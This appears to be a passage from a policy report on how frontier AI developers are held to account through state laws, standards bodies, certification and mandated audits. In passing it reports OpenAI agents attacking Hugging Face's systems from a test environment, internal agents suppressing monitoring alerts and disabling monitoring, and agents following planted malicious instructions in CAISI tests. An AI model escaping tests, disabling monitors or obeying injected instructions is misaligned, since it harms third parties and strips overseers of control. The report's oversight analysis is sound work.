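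Bonta may have chosen the older laws partly for their remedies. SB 53's enforcement section provides for a civil penalty, while the older laws let a judge order a company to change its conduct. California wants OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

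If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, which could make the total much larger. A million misled customers could in theory produce a penalty of $2.5 billion for each defendant. A court order restricting testing would probably matter more than a $400,000 penalty, since it could slow the development of new models.

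The older laws also cover more of OpenAI's conduct. Under them, a state lawyer can challenge years of public assurances about monitoring without proving that those assurances concerned a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Other attorneys general have taken similar approaches. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe.

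General consumer law gives a developer less advance notice of its duties. A developer can check its testing records against its framework before it releases a model, but it may struggle to predict whether a judge will call its testing "unfair" or a public nuisance. If the state wins on these grounds, the ruling may do little to clarify how to comply with SB 53.

Private plaintiffs, such as the four nonprofits, can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, whereas only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. This gives outsiders some recourse when officials decline to act, although private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge.

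### Was the attack reportable?

SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" is surprisingly narrow. Loss of control of a model, or theft of one, counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the attack on Hugging Face was far below that scale. Developers must also report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

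The attack caused no known injuries, so it would probably have to fall under the part of SB 53 about deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. The state could answer that the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. A later discovery, which Boone notes, might be a stronger candidate. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, but SB 53 would require evidence that a model had actually used deception to do so.

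Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot use that law to find out whether OpenAI reported the attack, or whether it did so within 15 days. The anonymised annual summaries may show how many incidents developers report, but they are unlikely to show whether or when a particular company reported one.

### New York's dedicated office

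New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but assigns responsibilities differently. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

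The amended Act also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will assess large developers and publish annual reports, and it can write rules and charge developers fees. California's Office of Emergency Services has a narrower role, which is mainly to receive reports.

A dedicated office could have helped with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its staff could read a framework when a company published it, notice an ambiguous sentence and ask what the company meant. They could then check the answer against the next release. An attorney general's lawyers, who also handle fraud, pollution and many other matters, are more likely to wait for a complaint before looking closely.

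New York has not yet shown that its office will work this way. The department has long examined financial companies, but testing a frontier model takes different skills, and the office will have to compete with developers for people who have them. It may also become reluctant to confront companies it deals with every week. An independent attorney general can offset that reluctance if the office shares its findings.

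### What verification still needs

*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, treats SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Singer and colleagues therefore defend SB 53's mix of trust and checking, an approach they took from an earlier report on frontier AI policy for California.

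So far California relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. The state can require a company to publish a framework, but in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex the evidence about autonomy came from OpenAI's own tests and experts. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which would presumably mean more outsiders able to test such claims. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to give those assessors any particular access.

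Singer and colleagues also want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents and to decide how to triage it. A broader definition would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, but it could also overwhelm officials with minor reports. A workable compromise might be to require a short notice for every escape from a test environment and a full report only when an agent reached someone else's systems. With more than 80 incidents at one company, officials would still need technical staff to identify which ones revealed a new danger.

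Lawmakers also had to choose which companies the law should cover. A fixed threshold for computing power is easy to check, but it can miss a capable model if better training methods let a developer build it with fewer operations. The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, even those with a dangerous model. The state will have to revisit both figures as the technology changes.

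Singer and colleagues also warn about recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities might then rise very quickly. A developer might build several generations of models before the state obtained records about the first. In that case, quarterly summaries of internal risks and lawsuits would both be too slow.

Competition for staff adds to the difficulty. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

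## Standards bodies: ISO certification and European standards

California lets each developer write its own safety rules, and the EU's code of practice lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. In other industries, standards bodies often settle such questions by getting experts to agree on requirements that apply to every company. AI standards so far deal mostly with how a company manages risk, and hardly at all with how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

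The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001. Its publishers, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are non-governmental bodies based in Geneva. According to CEPA, a research centre on transatlantic policy, companies certified under the standard include Anthropic, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services.

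### How AWS got its certificate

ISO and IEC published the ISO/IEC 42001 standard in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The company sets its own criteria for accepting risks. It must also review the standard's 38 suggested controls and justify any it leaves out.

Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks the certifiers. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out the competence and rigour that certifiers need for AI work. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria for approving a certifier. In January 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) became the first certifier that the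 UK Accreditation Service had accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

AWS announced its accredited certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic followed in January 2025. The accreditation bodies behind these early certificates had to work without ISO/IEC 42006, which was published only in July 2025. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the market, so the general rules presumably did not suit it well.

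Under the general rules, a certifier audits a company in two stages. It first reads the company's policies and checks that the company is ready for the second stage. It then interviews staff and samples records to see whether staff follow the policies. The company must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

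Suppose a developer's procedure requires a safety manager to sign a risk assessment before each release. The auditor samples five releases and finds one assessment unsigned. She records a failure, which the company has to explain and correct. At another developer, all five assessments are signed, but in one the manager accepted a substantial chance that the model would help someone make a pathogen. The auditor may have nothing to report, because the company set its own limit for acceptable risk and stayed within it.

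### What outsiders learn from it

Each certificate has a scope, which can cover much less than the whole company. AWS's certificate originally covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Google's and Microsoft's certificates also cover only parts of their AI operations. Anthropic lists its certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work.

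Anthropic (2025) described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. This reasonably describes what the certifier examined. But as CEPA notes, certification does not guarantee that Claude cannot be misused or that ChatGPT's answers will be accurate. It also doesn't establish that a company kept the promises in its safety framework, since the auditor checks the company against ISO/IEC 42001.

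The public can read very little about the audits. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the name of the standard and a date, 21 October 2025, but no scope or findings. Anyone who wants more has to request documents from Anthropic through its Trust Portal. The rules the certifier followed are in ISO/IEC 42006, which costs 159 Swiss francs.

A certifier that finds serious problems can suspend the certificate, narrow its scope or withdraw it. The company can still sell its models, but it may lose corporate customers who wanted the reassurance, or break contracts that require a certificate. This could badly hurt a small software vendor, but a frontier developer with a popular model would probably keep most of its customers.

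OpenAI was on CEPA's list of certificate holders within months of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A certifier can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint, but it normally keeps its findings confidential. OpenAI's customers therefore cannot tell from the certificate whether any auditor has looked at how the company isolates its tests.

### European standards with legal force

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also private organisations, but some of their standards have legal effects. The European Commission first asks them for a standard that supports a particular law. Their experts draft it, and the Commission reviews it. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard then carries a presumption of conformity.

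The European Commission's review is fairly demanding on paper. The Commission listed some of its criteria in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and any tests should be reproducible, so a clause requiring "appropriate testing" would fail.

CEN and CENELEC have been slow to produce AI standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were due in August 2025 but slipped to 2026 (Euronews, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to complex work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the effort of reaching consensus in an unusually large committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no precedent in international standards.

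By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were worried enough to change their procedures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public consultation, the organisations would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary.

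The first finished standard was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The citation came almost three and a half years after the original request, and the standard covers one of the ten subjects requested.

Partly because of this delay, the EU in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Some of these duties now start as late as 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards, which private committees write, as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

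None of these standards covers frontier models themselves. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems, while developers of general-purpose models have the code of practice. A developer that turned its model into a hiring tool could use EN 18286 for that tool, but the standard would not help it show that it had assessed the model's systemic risks under Article 55. The presumption of conformity in Article 55(2) is therefore unavailable for now.

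The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. ISO's management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include lost sales. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which a company could neglect while managing risks to its own objectives well.

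### The PIP breast implants

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 both concern how a company is managed more than what it produces. European regulators had already seen how this approach can fail with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants.

PIP needed a certificate to sell its implants in the EU, and in 1997 it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The certifier assessed the company's quality system and examined the implant's design file. The file specified an approved, medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel.

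TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel and the documents that would have revealed it. During those years the certifier did not test the implants or inspect the company's business records. The purchase records could have exposed PIP, because it bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

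A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013. The responsibility of PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was harder to settle. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but that a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all necessary steps to fulfil its obligations. The court left compensation largely to national law.

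Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. In a 2020 case brought by a health insurer, the court accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients for neglecting its duties. French courts reached contradictory decisions before the Paris Court of Appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

TÜV Rheinland could reasonably argue that PIP had set out to deceive it and that the law did not clearly require it to do more. The EU has since changed the law. Its 2017 medical device regulation requires certifiers to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test product samples.

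An AI developer could deceive a certifier in a similar way, by showing the auditor excellent test results for one version of a model and selling another with weaker safeguards. Reading the company's procedures alone would not reveal this, but comparing the tested files with those on the company's servers could. The auditor could also compare the company's computing bills with its list of training runs, much as TÜV Rheinland could have compared gel purchases with implant sales.

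The comparison with implants is limited because a laboratory can check whether an implant contains the approved gel, while no accepted test can establish that a frontier model is safe. A certifier that began testing models would still need someone to decide which tests to use and what results are good enough.

### NIST and CAISI

In the United States, much of this work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical guidance but does not regulate AI companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, covers some of the same topics as ISO/IEC 42001. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies that follow it.

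NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, deals more directly with frontier models. Its draft guidelines on misuse, first published in 2024, advise developers to anticipate how people could use a model to cause serious harm, and to manage that risk before releasing it. The guidelines are much closer in subject to a frontier developer's safety code than a general management standard is, but no company has to follow them.

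CAISI also tests models, and in September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When it planted malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on American models. The tests and findings were public, but CAISI had no power to make DeepSeek fix the problem. Some readers may also doubt the neutrality of a US agency that compares American products with Chinese ones.

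OpenAI reported in the same month that CAISI had found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its users. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, although CAISI had no power to require this.

Political support for NIST's work can also disappear. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed NIST to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) described this as an unfunded mandate in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

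### Who writes the standards

The main argument for leaving standards to bodies such as ISO and CEN is expertise. Many of the people who know how to build and test AI systems work for the companies that sell them, and the European Commission says it is reasonable for those companies to participate actively. Customers in Japan and Brazil can also recognise the same ISO certificate, whereas the AI Office's powers apply only to the EU market. European bodies can adopt an international standard in full when it fits EU law.

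Companies can also use this process to write easy rules for themselves. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 people who claimed to be involved in JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the AI standards (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55% in total. Only 13 (9%) came from civil society.

The Commission cites a survey of the committee's working groups, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. Neither this figure nor Corporate Europe Observatory's is very reliable. Corporate Europe Observatory worked mainly from people's online profiles, so it would have missed experts who don't advertise their membership. The survey's result depends on who replied and how they described themselves, and a consultant's clients may be impossible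 to identify.

How companies take part in standards work may matter more than how many people they send. A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has a branch, which lets it place staff in several delegations. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions. The expert then realised that they all had the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, added that drafting often starts from an empty page, so a company can offer its existing internal policy as a first draft. If the others accept most of it, the company already complies with the future standard.

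Smaller groups do have some influence. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on the risk management and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the work on inclusiveness. Both receive EU funding.

Outsiders cannot easily judge who shaped a standard, because the rules restrict access to working documents and forbid participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. According to an account on the AI Standards Hub, following the European drafts used to require either insider access to meetings or a lot of work piecing together minutes and draft work programmes. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. In the decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the Ombudsman found no maladministration and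 accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

Access to the finished European texts is improving. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it in the Official Journal, and it has now cited EN 18286. The ruling does not cover drafts, or international standards that play no part in EU law.

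Even an open and fairly drafted standard can be hard to enforce. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of a company that takes every required step to detect and reduce bias in its data, but whose system can still discriminate while complying with the law.

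### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues argue that one-off standards for auditing AI are insufficient and even harmful, because they multiply, contradict one another and quickly go out of date. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising auditing methods.

The main example is ChatGPT, which in less than a year gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. An audit standard written for the original product would not have covered much of what the later version could do. Outsiders can also change what a model does. In early 2023, programmers created AutoGPT, which linked several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers had not tested their models for this use because they treated them as systems that only produced text.

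Published test questions can also leak into a model's training data. A numerical limit on risk gives companies a reason to operate as close to that limit as they can, especially if extra safety costs money.

The proposed board would resemble the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules and answers new questions as they arise. It would set general principles, add minimum rules and interpret both in difficult cases. For example, before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the board could have said whether OpenAI's extra safeguards should apply to a model with high cyber capability but uncertain autonomy. Its answer would have guided other developers too.

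Manheim and colleagues also want stricter expectations of auditors. Like Brundage and colleagues, they think an audit should cover the whole company. They also want auditors to report serious safety failures even if the company fixes them before release. Otherwise a company could submit an unsafe model, use the auditor's findings to patch it and advertise a clean result. They would make any confidentiality agreement public, so that readers know what the auditor might have had to leave out.

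A permanent board could still be slow. JTC 21 has existed since 2021 and did not finish its first standard for the AI Act until 2026. The board would probably need authority to issue short, provisional rulings without waiting for broad consensus, which would make it easier for a few well-organised companies to influence them. Manheim and colleagues want industry to take part and concede that the board would not by itself prevent capture.

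They also want the board to give guidance and leave regulation to governments. American accounting rules are effective largely because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, requires listed companies to follow them. Without similar backing, an AI board could write excellent standards and the least careful developers could still ignore them.

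## Audits required by law: Illinois, California and Virginia

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. From 2028 the largest developers must have an auditor check every year whether they followed their own safety frameworks, and must publish a version of the report. California and Virginia do not require such audits and have started with the question of who is qualified to do them.

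### What Illinois requires

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, often called SB 315, passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Most of its duties closely resemble those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and it uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. The main difference is that Illinois requires an annual audit, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins.

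Only large developers need an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with Section 10, which requires it to:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year
- publish a transparency report with each new model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
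- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

Under its text, the Act requires an audit of compliance with only part of the Act, although the law firms Latham & Watkins and Cooley describe the audit as covering all of it. The deadline for reporting serious incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in sections the audit doesn't cover. The auditor therefore doesn't have to check whether the company reported an incident within the required 72 hours, but would check whether it followed the incident procedures in its framework.

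The check against the framework is probably the most useful part. If the Act had applied in February 2026, OpenAI's auditor would have had to decide whether the company's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and could have read the internal tests of the model's autonomy. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer with a lenient one could still get a clean report.

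The auditor mainly determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The Act does not define this phrase. In ordinary legal usage it means meeting the essential requirements despite minor lapses, so the auditor has to decide which requirements are essential. If a developer commits in its framework to running 20 tests before each release but runs only 19, an auditor who counts the tests would probably find substantial compliance. An auditor who notices that the missing test checked whether the model would help with pathogens might not.

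The report must also describe and explain any "material deviations" from Section 10, so readers might learn about the missing pathogen test even if the overall verdict was favourable. The Act doesn't define "material" either.

### Independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. No official has to approve the choice. The attorney general could perhaps argue afterwards that a report by an unqualified auditor did not count, but by then the year's audit would be wasted.

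The Act does not expressly stop a developer from hiring an auditor that helped write its framework, or from replacing one that wrote a critical report. It also sets no waiting period before an auditor's staff can take jobs at the developer. However, the audit report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for documents that could help an attacker, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of test records with the company's public claims, or to defend her conclusions if the company disputes them.

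The Act also doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models. An auditor could argue that she needs both, but the developer could reply that the Act entitles her only to "materials". Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is clearer. It would give evaluators access to the developer's most capable models, and they could expect reasonable answers to their questions (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026).

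### What outsiders can read

The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it, with a brief summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers much of the Act. The published report must explain the auditor's methods and the kinds of information she reviewed, so readers could tell whether the audit was based on a few policy documents or traced individual releases through the company's records.

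The developer decides what to redact, and can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. A published finding might still read "The company departed from its rule on [redacted] in [redacted] of its releases", with cybersecurity as the reason. Outsiders would learn that something went wrong, but not whether it was serious.

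State officials have no automatic right to the full report either. The Act lets them request a copy, but allows the same redactions. The attorney general could presumably demand an unredacted copy during an investigation. This seems to be why the Act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from the state's public-records law.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. Illinois could add a similar requirement without exposing any secrets. The auditor has already read the full text, so she could say whether the published version represented it fairly.

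### After a bad report

An auditor who finds material deviations must include recommendations in her report, but nothing else happens automatically. The developer does not have to adopt the recommendations and can keep selling the model.

A bad report is not itself a violation of the Act, but the conduct it describes may be. A large developer can be liable for a penalty if it:

- fails to follow its own framework
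- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to publish or submit a required document
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to have the required audit.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

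If a company gained $50 million by releasing a model early, as in the earlier example, Illinois would have to prove at least 18 violations to take away the gain, and California at least 50, even if courts imposed the maximum penalty each time. A company that expects a devastating report could also refuse to hire an auditor, which would cost it at most $1 million the first time. But customers and investors would notice the missing report, and the attorney general would have an obvious reason to investigate.

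An unfavorable audit report could still do a company considerable harm. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. A report from Illinois could also matter in California, where SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their frameworks. If a developer uses one framework nationwide, an Illinois auditor's finding that it broke a promise would be useful evidence for California's attorney general.

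### One developer's calendar

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later. Imagine a developer that already sells a frontier model in Illinois and earned $2 billion in 2026. Its calendar might look like this, with invented dates for hiring the auditor and receiving the report:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The developer needs a disclosure statement on file with the state, naming its owners and contacts. It also starts paying a share of the state's costs. |
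| During 2027 | It publishes a transparency report with each new model, reports critical incidents within 72 hours and sends summaries of internal risks, normally every three months. |
| 1 January 2028 | It must have a published framework and follow it. The audit duty begins. |
| 1 March 2028 | It hires an auditor. |
| 30 September 2028 | It receives the audit report. |
| 30 October 2028 | This is the last day to publish the summary and redacted report. |

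A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before its audit duty begins. Cooley gives January 2028 as the start date for the law as a whole, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in 2027. The law sets no later date for incident reports either. A developer without a current disclosure statement can face a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size.

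The Act requires the developer to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the developer could arguably hire one in December 2028 and publish the first report well into 2029. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers conduct a trial audit before the duty begins. A trial could help a company fix its faults early, and the Act would not require it to publish the results.

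### California's auditor registry

California has no general requirement for audits of frontier AI developers. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year, but legislators removed that requirement. Several other California AI bills also included audit requirements at some stage, but none of those requirements had become law by July 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was uncertainty about who could conduct audits and what standards auditors should apply.

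Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that begin to deal with this. The first, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first. "State law" here probably means California law, since auditors must list the Californian laws under which they work. An auditor who works only on the Illinois requirement might therefore not have to register, even if the developer is in San Francisco.

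Registration is weak evidence of competence. An applicant describes its services, lists its certifications and submits its standard procedures, but the law does not require the state to test the applicant's skills. The registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

AB 1405's rules on auditor conduct are stricter than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not audit its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Its report has to disclose gaps in the evidence or access it received, so a company could not keep its refusal to provide important records out of the report. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

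An earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore give a developer a favourable report and start negotiating a job there as soon as the audit ends.

The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If licensed accountants follow their profession's standards, the state treats them as meeting AB 1405's independence rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicating an established system, but an accounting licence is little evidence that someone understands frontier models.

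### Independent verification organisations and the legal shield

The second law, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations, which are AI auditors that the state has designated as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for choosing these organisations. The criteria must take account of technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or has poor cybersecurity.

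The law doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations or set a maximum level of risk for a model, so it mainly offers auditors a mark of quality. That mark could become useful in Illinois, where a developer might cite it as proof of its auditor's "demonstrated competence".

An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers a much larger reward. Private bodies would have certified AI systems, and the certificate would have created a legal presumption that could protect the developer in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026).

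This could have given companies a strong reason to accept demanding inspections voluntarily. A developer not persuaded by a $1 million fine might still agree to fix a dangerously weak safeguard in exchange for protection from a billion-dollar lawsuit. Courts could also have drawn on specialists' work when deciding whether a developer had been careful.

However, the shield would have shifted some of the risk from developers to the people their systems harmed. Certifiers who depend on developers for income may compete by being lenient, and a lenient certificate would have been as useful in court as a strict one unless the injured person could discredit it. If a shield like this had covered PIP breast implants, patients suing the manufacturer would have faced a presumption in its favour, based on visits during which the certifier never tested an implant. AI models also change so often that a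 certificate might describe a different version from the one that caused the harm.

The bill later dropped the shield. By January 2026 it proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). By June it directed the commission to write both minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise in fields ranging from healthcare to cybersecurity. The final law has no commission and leaves the criteria to the agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

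In a lawsuit over harm, a developer's audit under a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can present the audit as evidence of care. The injured person can answer that the auditor never examined the safeguard that failed, or that the developer ignored the auditor's recommendations. This seems a fair compromise, although it gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit.

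### Virginia's study

Virginia has moved more cautiously. As introduced, its HB 797 would have let verification organisations apply for a state licence, with an advisory board to help assess them, according to VPAP (2026), which tracks Virginia politics. Legislators reduced the bill to a study and then passed it by large majorities, and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April 2026.

The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission on technology to study whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible. The study must consider whether anyone can measure the relevant risks and what the framework would cost. The commission examines licensing only if it first recommends a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026, and the legislature budgeted $25,000 for the study.

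HB 797 does not license any auditor or require any company to hire one. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended. The coalition campaigns for audits, so its forecast may be optimistic.

### Too few auditors, no settled standard

Business groups opposing AB 1405 wrote in 2025 that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage of auditors in Illinois. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the necessary independence from developers.

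Despite the shortage, a handful of competent firms could do all the audits Illinois requires. The EU code's drafters expected its strictest duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies, and the Illinois thresholds probably cover no more than that. The fixed start date should also help, because firms can hire specialists now knowing that developers will need them in 2028. The greater difficulty may be that an auditor with so few possible clients could lose much of its business by offending one of them.

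The lack of an agreed standard is harder to solve. Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established body of rules, but frontier safety has no equivalent. The Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason. Its representative told legislators that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of inconsistent quality, according to Citizen Portal.

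How much this matters depends on the promise under audit. An auditor can check a promise of ten days' outside testing against contracts, access logs and release dates. To check a promise of "adequate" safeguards, she must rely far more on her own judgement unless a standard defines the word. The Act also doesn't specify how thoroughly an auditor must test for deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance are meant to settle.

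California's work could eventually help, but it will come late for the first Illinois audits. The criteria for verification organisations are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the registry may not open until a year later. But waiting for a finished standard would delay what auditors learn by conducting audits, such as which records are missing and which rules are too vague. Standards bodies could also use the published reports to decide what a standard needs to cover.

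### Opposition from Washington

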